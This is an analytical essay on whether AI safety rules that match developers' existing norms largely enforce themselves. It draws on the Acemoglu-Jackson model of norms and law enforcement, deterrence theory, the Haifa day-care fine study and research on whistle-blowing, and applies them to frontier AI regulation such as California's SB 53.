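# Industry norms and compliance with AI safety rules: when developers police themselves and when they resist

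## What does it mean for a safety rule to fit an industry's norms?

Industry norms are behaviour that the members of an industry expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. A safety rule fits these norms when it requires what companies already do and approve of. The companies, their staff and their peers can then largely enforce it themselves. Companies are more likely to resist a rule that conflicts with the norms, whether by breaking it, suing or lobbying.

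Two possible rules for artificial intelligence (AI) illustrate the contrast. One would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework. This is a policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Major developers already publish these frameworks, and California's legislature called them "an industry best practice" in its 2025 law on frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The other rule would require a developer to get government permission before training a model. Developers currently decide for themselves when to start training.

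Requiring developers to get permission before training a model is still only a proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments may soon require "preapprovals for frontier training runs". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and model review processes in place. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. Senator Sanders is the first prominent American politician to ask for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

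### Practice norms and approval norms

Scholars disagree about what counts as a norm. Some mean only what people in a group normally do, while others add that people must also think the behaviour right. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, use the word only when people hold such attitudes, and call other regular behaviour a convention. In this sense, a seller who offers high quality purely because a good reputation brings future profits is following a convention, even if it looks like pride in the work. So is a developer that publishes a safety framework only to reassure customers, and it might stop once doing so was no longer profitable. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, instead define a norm as a social rule that does not depend on government to create or enforce it. They count standard business practice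 as a norm and accept that norms and laws can overlap, as with theft.

A practice norm is what most members of a group do, and an approval norm is what most members think people ought to do. Psychologists call these descriptive and injunctive norms.

Approval norms and practice norms can differ. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) describes an experiment on this in a hospital car park. Most people disapprove of littering, so the approval norm stayed the same throughout. The psychologists changed the apparent practice norm by sometimes covering the floor with handbills, sweet wrappers and cigarette ends and sometimes clearing it. They then left a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car and recorded whether 139 returning visitors littered with it. In the littered car park 41% dropped it on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. The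 gap widened to 54% compared with 6% when a member of the research team first dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the state of the floor.

In a second experiment, on a path in an amusement park, 18% of people littered when the path was clean and 10% when it had a single piece of litter, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bergquist and colleagues confirmed the effect of clean and dirty surroundings in a 2021 replication, described in FORRT's *Social Norms*, but they observed that one piece of litter could be enough to lead people to break the norm. These studies measured littering by individuals, so their percentages can't be used to predict how AI companies will behave. The studies do show why researchers have to measure practice and approval separately.

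Government approval before a model's release may be becoming a practice that AI developers follow without much liking it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "Bad news". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that release now requires approval in practice. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes the administration's actions, and two companies over one summer are weak evidence of an industry-wide practice. The events also concern only release and did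 not change decisions about training.

Some outsiders support third-party audits, in which an independent body examines a developer's safety practices, but such audits are not yet established practice. An earlier draft of California's law would have required them annually, following a state working group's recommendation to use third-party assessments. The draft delayed the requirement until 2030 because AI auditors were still a "nascent industry", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The working group's support does not show that developers approve. When a federal draft bill proposed audits by government-licensed bodies, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported pushback from the industry.

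Norm fit is how close a rule's requirements are to the practice and approval norms of those it binds. Norm conflict means the requirements are far from those norms. Most rules fall somewhere in between, and parts of the same rule can differ. Requiring major developers to publish a safety framework adds little to what they already do, but requiring them to comply with it may add much more, since a company could previously depart from its own policy without a legal penalty.

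A rule can fit an industry's norms and still be a bad rule. Posner and Rasmusen note that norms, like laws, can be bad. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes AI developers' voluntary policies because the companies define what safety means, evaluate whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results. A law that copied this arrangement would fit the industry's norms very well but might change very little.

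### Two meanings of self-policing

Self-policing sometimes means that a company finds, reports and corrects its own breaches. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) offers reduced civil penalties to companies that do this. The agency divides a penalty into the money the company gained from the breach and a punitive part. It waives the punitive part if the company meets nine conditions. Among other things, the company must discover the violation through an audit or a compliance system, disclose it within 21 days and correct it. A company that finds the violation less systematically but meets the other eight conditions gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part. The agency can still collect the economic gain, so that companies don't profit from delay.

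By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. They did so under the threat of public enforcement, meaning inspection, investigation and penalties by a government body. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey that the agency cites, more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said they did so partly to find violations before government inspectors did.

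Other writers focus on staff and business partners who report one another. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson, whose model of law enforcement depends on this kind of whistle-blowing, illustrate it on VoxEU with the example of duelling. Louis XIII outlawed duels in France in 1626, and the crown even executed officers who took part. Yet estimates suggest that French officers fought over 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. Enforcing the ban depended on participants or witnesses informing the authorities, which they did not want to do.

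AI law has begun to support reporting by staff. California's *SB 53* (2025) protects frontier developers' employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Legislators removed the protections for contractors before the bill passed.

Both forms count as self-policing because the regulated companies, their staff or their peers, rather than the state, detect and correct the breach. However, they depend on different motives. A company has reason to report itself when disclosure would hurt it less than discovery by an inspector. An engineer who reports an employer usually has to believe that the breach is wrong, and may suffer for saying so. Posner and Rasmusen point out that people who enforce a norm take on the burden voluntarily, and that punishment may never come if it depends on many people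 learning about the violation. This is a serious limit in AI because a company can rarely see how a rival tests its models, although the rival's own staff are better placed to notice a violation.

### How companies respond to a rule

Obedience and disobedience are only two of the options. While a rule is in force, a company can choose between:

- full compliance, where its conduct changes as the rule intends or already matches it;
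- symbolic compliance, where it produces the documents or offices that the rule asks for without changing the conduct that the rule aims at;
- reinterpretation, where it reads the terms so narrowly that its own conduct falls outside them;
- open breach, where it carries on as before and accepts the risk of a penalty.

A company can also act against the rule itself, before or after it takes effect:

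- refusal to sign, if the rule is a voluntary commitment or a code of practice;
- litigation, which asks a court to strike the rule down or narrow it;
- lobbying, which aims to weaken the rule, delay it or have the legislature repeal it.

Symbolic compliance is the hardest of these to detect from outside, because all the paperwork can be in order. A developer could publish a detailed safety framework, appoint a safety officer and then release a model that it should have withheld under its own thresholds. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem, because their law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

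Backlash is resistance to a rule, and the term covers both breaking the rule and fighting it politically. Evidence of one does not establish the other. To show that companies break a rule, a researcher needs inspection records, incident reports, staff testimony or a comparison between what a company promised and what it did. Evidence of political resistance comes from court filings, lobbying disclosures and public statements. Acemoglu and Jackson's finding that laws in strong conflict with norms "backfire" concerns lawbreaking. A trade association's campaign against a bill does not confirm this finding, because the association's members may fully obey the law once it passes. A company may also secretly break a law that it praises publicly.

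Journalists and legislators can usually see lobbying, while breaches are often known only inside the company. A count of known episodes would therefore overstate how common political resistance is relative to breaches. Companies also lobby against rules just because they are expensive, so opposition alone does not prove that a rule conflicts with anyone's norms.

### Whose norms count

A rule binds a whole company, but a frontier developer contains several groups of people, each with its own norms. McAdams and Rasmusen distinguish organisational norms, which an institution sets centrally and often formally, from group norms, which hold within a particular group. A published safety framework is an organisational norm. The engineers' view of which test results are too alarming to ignore is a group norm, and it may be stricter or looser than the framework.

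Executives decide what the company signs, publishes and supports in public. Engineers and safety staff run the tests and are likely to see a breach first. Investors bear much of the financial cost of a delayed release, so they have reason to dislike rules that slow development. Rival companies' behavior makes up most of the industry's practice norm, and a developer that tests for an extra month may lose customers to a rival that does not.

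These groups do not always agree. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, Anthropic supported California's bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other business associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Such associations also represent many companies that train no frontier models, so their opposition may not show that the bill conflicted with the norms of the companies that do.

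Statements by executives need similar care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish risk mitigation plans before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is good evidence of what he approves of, weaker evidence of what Anthropic's investors approve of, and no evidence of what executives elsewhere approve of.

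Which group matters most depends on the type of response. Executives and investors largely determine whether a company sues or lobbies, whereas whistle-blowing depends on staff. A rule that delayed releases until safety tests were complete might fit the safety team's norms but conflict with the investors'. The company could then lobby against the rule while its own staff report breaches of it.

### The kinds of AI rule

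Most of the rules in dispute are voluntary commitments, US state laws or European Union law. Voluntary commitments are public pledges with no legal penalty for breaking them, such as those companies made to the White House in July 2023 and later at the AI summit in Seoul. The main state laws on frontier developers are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the two. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and companies may sign a code of practice that offers a way to meet them. A company can decline to sign a pledge or a code, but a statute binds it regardless, so it can resist only by breaking the law, challenging it in court or lobbying against it.

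## Why would a rule that fits norms largely enforce itself?

When a rule fits an industry's norms, most companies comply with it and can report the few that don't. If most companies were breaking the rule, few would report a business partner, because the investigation might uncover their own breaches. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, working paper 2014, revised and published 2017) models this difference mathematically.

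Public enforcement often depends on such reports. Acemoglu and Jackson cite 2014 data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips accounted for 42.2% of initial fraud detections, management reviews for 16.0% and law enforcement agencies for 2.2%. The data cover occupational fraud, where the employer is often the victim and has reason to welcome a tip. A company that skips a safety test to save time has no such reason, so the figures may overstate how often tips reveal breaches of safety rules.

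Acemoglu and Jackson also compare Greece, where taxpayers evaded about 30% of taxes in 2011, with the United Kingdom, where they evaded 7%. Part of the gap comes from Greece's larger shadow economy, which made up 29.5% of its output between 1996 and 2006, against 12.9% in the UK. They attribute another part to norms, since few Greeks would report a neighbour for something so common. The comparison is consistent with their model, but the two countries differ in too many ways for it to be a test.

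### How the model works

The model applies to people or companies. Each company has a type, θ, between 0 and 1, which is the level of some harmful behaviour it prefers. For product safety, 0 could stand for the most careful production and 1 for the most careless. The company chooses its behaviour, b, before it is randomly paired with another company. In one of the paper's examples, the partners combine their components into a single consumer product.

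A law caps behaviour at L. The government observes each pair of companies with probability η. When it doesn't observe a pair, a company that obeyed the cap can report a partner that didn't. An offender that is observed or reported pays a fine, φ, and has to reduce its behaviour to L, so its actual behaviour, B, can be lower than the behaviour it chose, b.

Each company tries to keep this total as low as possible:

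a(B − θ)² + (1 − a)(B − B′)² + harm from other companies' behaviour + φ if caught

B′ is the partner's actual behaviour. The company's loss from departing from its own preference is a(B − θ)², and its loss from a mismatch with the partner is (1 − a)(B − B′)². The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and the higher it is, the more the company follows its own preference rather than trying to match its partner.

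Business partners whose practices don't match run into practical problems. If one company wants to hide half of a transaction from the tax authority and its partner wants to hide a quarter, their accounts will not agree. A careful manufacturer loses money when a partner's poor component spoils the finished product, and the careless partner has trouble fitting its component to a better one.

In the basic model, a law-abiding company always reports an offending partner. The company loses nothing by reporting, and doing so brings the partner's behaviour closer to its own and reduces the harm it suffers. Companies that break the law cannot report, on the assumption that the investigation would expose them too. On VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson add that offenders have less to gain from reporting because they are well matched with other offenders.

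Acemoglu and Jackson use "norm" to mean the range of behaviour that companies expect to see from one another, which is a practice norm. They leave approval norms out of their equations, although they mention that people might also report behaviour because it offends their moral values.

### Why the same law can produce obedience or widespread breach

Without a law, each company chooses a weighted average of its own preference and the average preference in the population, E[θ]:

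b(θ) = aθ + (1 − a)E[θ]

Once there is a law, some threshold type θ* divides the population. Companies below the threshold obey and companies above it break the law. A company that obeys chooses

b(θ) = aθ + (1 − a)x, or L if L is lower

where x is the average behaviour it expects from a partner, counting anything above the cap as L. It can count this way because it will report any partner that goes higher.

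A company that breaks the law chooses

b(θ) = aθ + (1 − a)E[θ | θ > θ*]

where the last expression is the average type among offenders. It ignores law-abiding partners when it makes this choice. They will report it, and its behaviour will end up at L whatever it chose. Its choice matters only when it meets another offender and no inspector is watching, so it aims to match other offenders. This makes its behaviour worse than it would have been without any law.

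A situation is an equilibrium if no company would do better by changing its own choice, given what it expects the others to do. Full compliance is an equilibrium if there is any fine. When everyone else obeys, an offender's partner is certain to report it, so the offender pays the fine and ends up at L, where it could have gone without a fine.

If the fine is below a critical level, there are also equilibria in which some companies break the law. Many of their partners are breaking it too and so cannot report them, which leaves many breaches unreported. Preferences, the cap and the fine are the same as under full compliance, and only expectations differ. If the fine is above the critical level, full compliance is the only equilibrium. Under some technical conditions, full compliance and the equilibrium with the most law-breaking are both stable, so a small disturbance doesn't move companies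 away from either.

### A worked example

Suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a is 0.5 and the cap is 0.6. There are no inspections (η = 0), and mismatch is the only harm companies suffer from one another's behaviour. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper, but all the results below follow from its equations.

Without a law, a company's behaviour is 0.5θ + 0.25, which ranges from 0.25 for the most careful company to 0.75 for the least careful and averages 0.50. The cap of 0.6 forbids what the least careful 30% of companies were doing.

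If everyone obeys the cap, average behaviour falls to about 0.465. Companies below type 0.735 choose 0.5θ + 0.232, and the rest choose exactly 0.6. The law affects even careful companies that were never near the cap, because they now expect better behaviour from their partners and adjust to it.

With a fine of about 0.0043, there is also an equilibrium in which types above 0.8 break the law. The fine is in the same units as the squared distances in the formula, so it has no equivalent in money. The average type among these offenders is 0.9, so an offender of type θ chooses 0.5θ + 0.45. Their behaviour ranges from 0.85 to 0.95, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 without a law.

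To check the fine, take a company of type 0.8, which should be indifferent between obeying and breaking the law. It meets a law-abiding partner 80% of the time. Its behaviour is then 0.6 whatever it chose, but it pays the fine only if it broke the law. The other 20% of the time, it meets an offender. If it has obeyed, it stays at 0.6 and reports the partner, with a loss of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.02. If it has broken the law, it stays at 0.85, which is close to both its own preference and its partner's behaviour, so its loss is only about 0.0029.

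Breaking the law therefore saves about 0.0171 in one meeting out of five, or 0.0034 on average. The company pays φ in four meetings out of five, so it breaks even when φ is about 0.0043.

In this equilibrium, companies choose an average behaviour of about 0.525, higher than the 0.50 they chose without a law. Their actual behaviour averages only about 0.477, because most offenders are reported and forced down to the cap. Even with a fifth of companies in breach, actual behaviour is better than it would be without the law, though worse than the 0.465 under full compliance.

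The example also has a tipping point, at which about 7.6% of companies break the law. Below that share, an offender meets too few other offenders to make breaking the law worth the fine, and lawbreaking dies out. Above it, lawbreaking becomes more attractive and spreads until it reaches 20%. Two industries with the same preferences and penalties could end up with different rates of lawbreaking because one started with a few more offenders.

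### Higher fines and stricter caps

A small increase in the fine persuades some offenders to obey but makes the rest behave worse. The mildest offenders start obeying, so the remaining ones expect to meet more extreme partners and raise their own behaviour to match. In the example, raising the fine from 0.0043 to 0.005 reduces the share of offenders from 20% to about 17%, while a company of type 0.9 raises its behaviour from 0.90 to about 0.91. More inspections have the same two effects.

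A large increase in the fine removes the problem. In the example, once the fine exceeds about 0.0053, partial breach is no longer an equilibrium and every company obeys.

A stricter cap usually has the opposite effect of a higher fine. It makes the law harder to obey, so more companies break it. The new offenders behave less extremely than the existing ones, who moderate their behaviour slightly to match. The table applies the model's equations to four caps, with the example's other numbers unchanged. The last two columns describe the equilibrium with the most lawbreaking at a fine of 0.0043.

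| Cap | Companies whose earlier behaviour it forbids | Fine needed to rule out partial breach | Companies in breach | Average actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% | 0.002 | 0% | 0.495 |
| 0.63 | 24% | 0.004 | 0% | 0.477 |
| 0.60 | 30% | 0.005 | 20% | 0.477 |
| 0.40 | 70% | 0.019 | 41% | 0.415 |

The third column shows why, in the model, a rule that fits norms largely enforces itself. A cap that forbids what 10% of companies were doing needs a fine of only 0.002 to guarantee compliance, even without inspectors. A cap that forbids what 70% were doing needs a fine about nine times as large.

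If companies expect breach, caps of 0.63 and 0.60 lead to the same average behaviour, so a regulator would gain nothing by choosing the stricter one, although it would do better if companies expected obedience. Breach appears suddenly between these two caps. At 0.62, about 16% of companies break the law in the worst equilibrium, and average behaviour is 0.480, slightly higher than under the looser cap of 0.63.

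In the example, more companies break the strictest cap than any other, but it also produces the best average behaviour. Acemoglu and Jackson show that overly strict laws can make average behaviour worse, but this depends on the distribution of types and does not happen at 0.40 in the example. "Backfire" can mean that more companies break a law or that the harmful behaviour increases, and the first can happen without the second.

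If a partner's behaviour is harmful enough, a stricter cap has the opposite effect and reduces violations, because companies obey so that they can still report. In the 2014 version, this could happen only in small populations, because each company's harm was spread over everyone else. The 2017 version separates the harm done by a partner from that done by everyone else, so the reversal can also happen in large populations.

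In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, full compliance is not always the best outcome. When offenders do little harm to others, total welfare is higher if the law does not interfere when they deal with one another, since forcing two careless partners down to the cap makes both worse off. Acemoglu and Jackson note that this may not hold when the harm is very large. Rules on catastrophic AI risks are meant to prevent such harm, so the result is a poor argument for tolerating breaches.

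### Sudden and gradual tightening

Acemoglu and Jackson's best-known claim is that a sudden, strict law can cause widespread lawbreaking where a series of smaller steps would not. The formal result (Proposition 8 in the working paper, Proposition 5 in the published version) uses a second version of the model, in which each company chooses its behaviour once, then meets a partner from the previous generation and later one from the next. Companies that obeyed the law in force when they started are exempt from later changes.

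Suppose every company's behaviour is around 0.5 and the government suddenly caps it at 0.2. An older company could report a new partner whose behaviour is 0.5, but the partner would then have to drop to 0.2, creating a mismatch of 0.3 between them. The older company therefore stays silent. The new generation expects this, so all of its companies break the law. In later generations, some companies obey because they prefer low behaviour and can report partners that are no longer exempt. Lawbreaking declines but never disappears, and behaviour settles at the equilibrium with the most lawbreaking.

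If the government instead lowers the cap in small steps, each generation has to depart only slightly from the one before. It obeys, and its behaviour becomes the norm that the next generation tries to match. The cap eventually reaches 0.2, and everyone still complies.

The proof covers only a narrow set of cases:

- Companies consider only the older partner when they choose their behaviour and ignore the one they will meet later.
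- The old law restricted nobody, and the new cap is below even the most careful company's current behaviour.
- Companies care almost entirely about matching their partners, so a is close to zero.
- There are some inspections, but they are rare.

The worked example falls outside these limits because, when a is 0.5, the new cap would have to be below −0.25, which is impossible. Acemoglu and Jackson say that the general insight holds for all parameter values and that they chose the special case to make the contrast clear, but they prove the insight only for that case.

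The conditions in the published proof also conflict. The argument for gradual tightening requires *a* to be smaller than ηφ, the fine a company can expect from inspections alone. But *a* is also the most a company could gain by breaking a law that obedient partners would report. If the expected fine exceeds that gain, the second generation after a sudden change would already obey, and the lasting breach that the proposition describes could not occur.

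The idea still seems to hold when a is higher. If each step is small, older companies that obeyed the previous cap would still report a large breach, so public inspectors would only have to deter the small breaches those companies tolerate. This argument differs from the published one, and neither shows that gradual tightening works through self-policing alone.

Requiring developers to get government permission before training a model would be a sudden change of this kind, but that does not mean developers would be likely to break the rule. The proposition assumes that inspectors see very little, and a large training run may be easier for a government to detect than a dishonest tax return.

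### Badly fitted laws and like-minded partners

A law that conflicts with norms can also weaken a different law that fits them. Acemoglu and Jackson extend the model to two kinds of behaviour, each with its own cap and partner. A company that has broken either law cannot report a breach of the other, because an official investigating pollution may also look at the tax records.

If the second law is about as strict as the first, it improves compliance with the first, because companies that obey both laws can report partners in both areas and so have more reason to obey. If the second law is extremely strict, almost everyone breaks it and can no longer report anything, so more companies break the first law too. Acemoglu and Jackson cannot say in general which effect is larger for laws between these extremes. They also assume that a company that is careless in one area is equally careless in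 the other.

Acemoglu and Jackson apply this result to the "broken windows" theory of Kelling and Wilson, which holds that tolerating minor offences such as vandalism and fare-dodging leads to serious crime. They agree that minor lawbreaking can encourage serious lawbreaking, but they trace the problem to laws that turn much of a neighbourhood into offenders who avoid the police. They would rather decriminalise moderate behaviour than punish it more severely.

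An AI law that combined incident reporting with a very strict limit on training might create a similar problem. A developer that had exceeded the limit would be reluctant to report an incident if the report would bring in investigators. It might still report if the regulator handled incident reports separately from enforcement.

In the basic model, partners meet by chance, but in practice offenders often seek each other out. When Acemoglu and Jackson add a probability q that a company meets a partner of exactly its own type, more companies break the law as q rises. Law-abiding companies also gain from better matches, but offenders gain more because they avoid reports and fines as well. This would help explain why private reporting does little against smuggling or duelling. Tax evasion and unsafe products are easier to police this way because a dishonest company often has to deal with honest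 ones.

### How well the model fits AI developers

The model applies to partners who can observe each other and who lose from a mismatch, but two frontier developers are rivals. A developer that delays a release to complete a required test would benefit if a rival had to do the same, so it has a motive to report a rival that skips it. However, it usually lacks the evidence, and Acemoglu and Jackson note in the 2014 version of their paper that this limits reports between competitors in general.

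Staff are more plausible whistle-blowers. In the published version, Acemoglu and Jackson describe a worker whose employer runs an excessively risky workplace and whose main recourse is to report it. An AI engineer who wants thorough testing but whose company cuts it short is in a similar position. Acemoglu and Jackson say the model could be adapted to two separate groups, workers who can report employers and employers who can fire workers, but they do not work out the results.

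The central mechanism changes when the potential reporters are staff instead of partner companies. In the original model, breaches spread because each new offender leaves one fewer potential reporter. An engineer, however, can still report an employer when every other developer is breaking the rule. Widespread breaches would silence staff only if they changed what staff thought acceptable or if staff had taken part themselves. Acemoglu and Jackson find that reporting increases greatly when offenders who come forward receive an amnesty, which suggests that protecting engineers who helped with a breach could also increase reporting a lot.

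Engineers also choose their employers. If people who worry about risk avoid or leave careless companies, the remaining staff will tend to share the company's attitude, as when offenders deal mainly with each other. Employees would then be least likely to report violations at the companies where reports are most needed.

The basic model leaves out any personal harm to those who report, and Acemoglu and Jackson acknowledge that they do not model retaliation. An extension adds a fixed loss for reporting. If that loss is 0.01 in the worked example, a company that behaves at 0.5 would tolerate a partner at up to about 0.67, although the legal cap is 0.6. The limit is therefore looser in practice, and those whose own behaviour is furthest below the cap are the first to report. A reward can offset the loss. The US Internal Revenue Service pays informants up to 30% of the taxes and penalties it recovers,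 and one former UBS banker received $104 million.

Laboratory experiments suggest that these incentives matter. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken their other motives. They also found that the prospect of being judged by others could raise or lower reporting. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, found that participants made more reports when protection was easy to obtain. Participants risk far less than an engineer who may lose a career, so these results are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

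Companies may also obey to protect their reputation, even when nobody would report them. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole (2025) explain compliance through honour and stigma, and treat a law as a statement of society's values. On this view, a rule that fits what people approve of could enforce itself without whistle-blowers. A law may also influence what people approve of. Lane et al. (2023) study this by comparing how people judge behaviour just above and just below a legal limit, such as the alcohol limit for drivers.

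The small number of frontier developers creates another difficulty. Companies in the model know the distribution of behaviour but not which company they will be paired with, whereas frontier developers know their rivals by name and can respond to a particular company's decision. Among ten developers, one offender would be 10% of the industry, which is above the tipping point in the worked example. One company's open breach could therefore change what all the others expect, although the equations do not cover this kind of response.

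The model also treats a law as a limit on a quantity that a partner can see perfectly. Many AI rules require a company to publish a document or carry out a procedure, and a company can comply with these only symbolically. The model doesn't include this possibility, since each company either exceeds the limit or does not.

In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, detection also comes early enough to correct the behaviour. They say their results would change little if some harm had already occurred, as long as enforcement could still reduce part of it. That condition is reasonable for a developer that has skipped a test and can still run it, but less so for one that has published the weights of a dangerous AI model (the numerical values that allow anyone to run it), because nobody can recall the copies.

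In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, companies can obey the law or break it, but they cannot lobby against it or challenge it in court. Acemoglu and Jackson take laws as given and leave collective decisions about them to future research. This omission matters more for AI than for tax evasion by small businesses, because a few large developers can afford to fight a rule openly and may prefer that to breaking it.

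Politics could also weaken the case for gradual tightening. Each small step would give developers another chance to lobby against the next, while a single strict law would give them fewer chances. Acemoglu and Jackson acknowledge this possibility in a footnote, citing research on the French Revolution to suggest that radical change can succeed by breaking the existing political balance.

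## Why do firms resist some rules and comply in name only with others?

Acemoglu and Jackson explain lawbreaking by who can report it. Other researchers leave out informers and explain a company's response to a rule by the cost of a breach, the regulator's conduct, how reasonable the rule is, or how vague the law is.

### Weighing the gain against the penalty

The simplest explanation is deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker formalised in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company breaks a rule when

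g > pF

where g is its gain from the breach, p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish it, and F is the penalty. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $4 million, the fine is $30 million and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected penalty is $3 million, so the developer skips the test. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 15%, the expected penalty becomes $4.5 million and the developer runs it.

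Norms play no part in this calculation. Companies may break a rule more often when it forbids common practice, but only because such a rule costs more to obey. If two rules cost the same to obey and carry the same expected penalty, companies should obey them equally often, whatever their engineers think of the rules.

Deterrence can also explain responses other than openly breaking a rule. A company would sue or lobby when the likely savings from a weaker rule exceed the cost of seeking one. It would comply in name only when inspectors check its documents but not its conduct.

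McAdams and Rasmusen keep the calculation but add motives that have nothing to do with money. People feel guilt when they break their own moral principles, even if nobody finds out. They suffer from disapproval only if they believe that others know, so secrecy protects them from it. If m is the combined weight of these motives, the condition for a breach becomes

g > pF + m

The value of m depends on the feelings of the people who make a company's decisions. If m is worth $2 million in the example, the developer runs the test even at the lower detection rate, but it would skip the test again if the saving rose to $6 million. The source of m also matters, because engineers who would feel guilty have a reason to run a test that no outsider could check, while executives who fear only disapproval do not.

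### Fines that replace moral motives

The last formula assumes that a fine leaves m unchanged. If the fine reduces m, economists say that it crowds out the moral motive.

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups for four weeks. They then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres and kept the other four as a control group. Parents who were at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70 at the time. Babysitters then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The researchers removed the fine after twelve weeks and kept counting for another four.

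The six centres averaged 8.0 late pickups a week each before the fine, 16.4 while it was in force and 18.7 after it ended. Over the same periods, the control group's average fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then to 8.3.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents learned from the fine how a centre would respond to lateness. Their contract said nothing about it, so they could not be sure that a centre would tolerate lateness, and it might have expelled a child. Once there was a fine, they could infer that nothing worse would happen. The second is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. They had thought the teacher who waited was doing them a favour, which they should not abuse, and now they saw a service that they could buy. To account for the last four weeks, this explanation must also assume that parents went on treating the service as a commodity after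 its price fell to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation.

If a small fine for late incident reports leads developers to file more of them late, the regulator's remedy depends on the reason. If developers infer from the fine that they face nothing worse, a credible threat to suspend a model's release should reverse the effect. If the fine makes lateness seem acceptable, the regulator would have to persuade developers that late reports are wrong and not merely expensive.

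A French town combined both remedies. From January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine fined parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town designed the fine with a working group that included parents, and it stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could expel a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the different result, but the town introduced them together, so it is unclear which mattered. Only about 0.6% of pickups were late before the fine, which suggests that a fine does not always destroy a strong norm.

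Surveys that described the day-care situation to online respondents did not reproduce the Haifa result either. Respondents said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and went back to their original answers once the fine ended. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than recorded pickups, but crowding out clearly doesn't always happen.

If fines remove a developer's moral objections to breaking a rule, a small fine could be worse than none, although a large one would still work. Plain deterrence cannot produce this pattern. Suppose a developer would gain $4 million by skipping a test, but its staff's moral objections are equivalent to a $5 million loss, so it runs the test without any fine. If a fine with an expected cost of $3 million removed those objections, the developer would skip the test. Only an expected cost above $4 million would restore compliance.

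### Fair procedure

People may also obey a rule they dislike because they think the authority behind it is entitled to decide. The psychologist Tom Tyler tested this idea in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) by interviewing 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering. Perceived legitimacy predicted residents' behaviour better than perceived risk of punishment did.

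Tyler found that legitimacy depended heavily on procedure. People cared whether officials had listened to them, applied the rules neutrally and treated them with respect, often more than they cared about winning. A developer that argued against a testing rule and lost should therefore be more willing to follow it than one that never got a hearing. Deterrence predicts no difference, because the rule, its cost and the penalty would be the same in both cases.

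In the interviews, individuals described their own behaviour, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. A company's lawyers may also care less about respectful treatment than a driver stopped by the police does.

In a laboratory experiment summarised by UniDistance, a Swiss distance-learning university, compliance was high whether the legal norm required participants to be generous or selfish. This gives some support to the idea of a general duty to obey, and it counts against the claim that compliance depends on how well a rule fits existing norms. However, companies have far more money at stake, and they can hire lawyers to contest a duty that laboratory participants simply accept.

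### Unreasonable rules

Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of people obey any regulation automatically and 5% try to evade it. The other 75% obey as long as they think the authorities will catch the 5%. Regulators have long relied on this idea, but the legal scholar Coglianese (2024) questions whether punishing a few "bad apples" is enough to make the rest of an industry comply. The percentages are also hard to check because, according to *Building Better Compliance*, nobody routinely collects data on corporate compliance across industries the way the US Justice Department collects data on crime victims.

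In *Going by the Book* (1982), the political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan consider how regulation affects the majority of companies, which are willing to comply. They call a requirement unreasonable if obeying it would not bring the intended benefit, or would cost far more than the benefit is worth. Legislators often write uniform rules with the worst companies in mind. A rule that is sensible on average can be pointless at a particular site, but an inspector who applies the rules strictly will enforce it there anyway.

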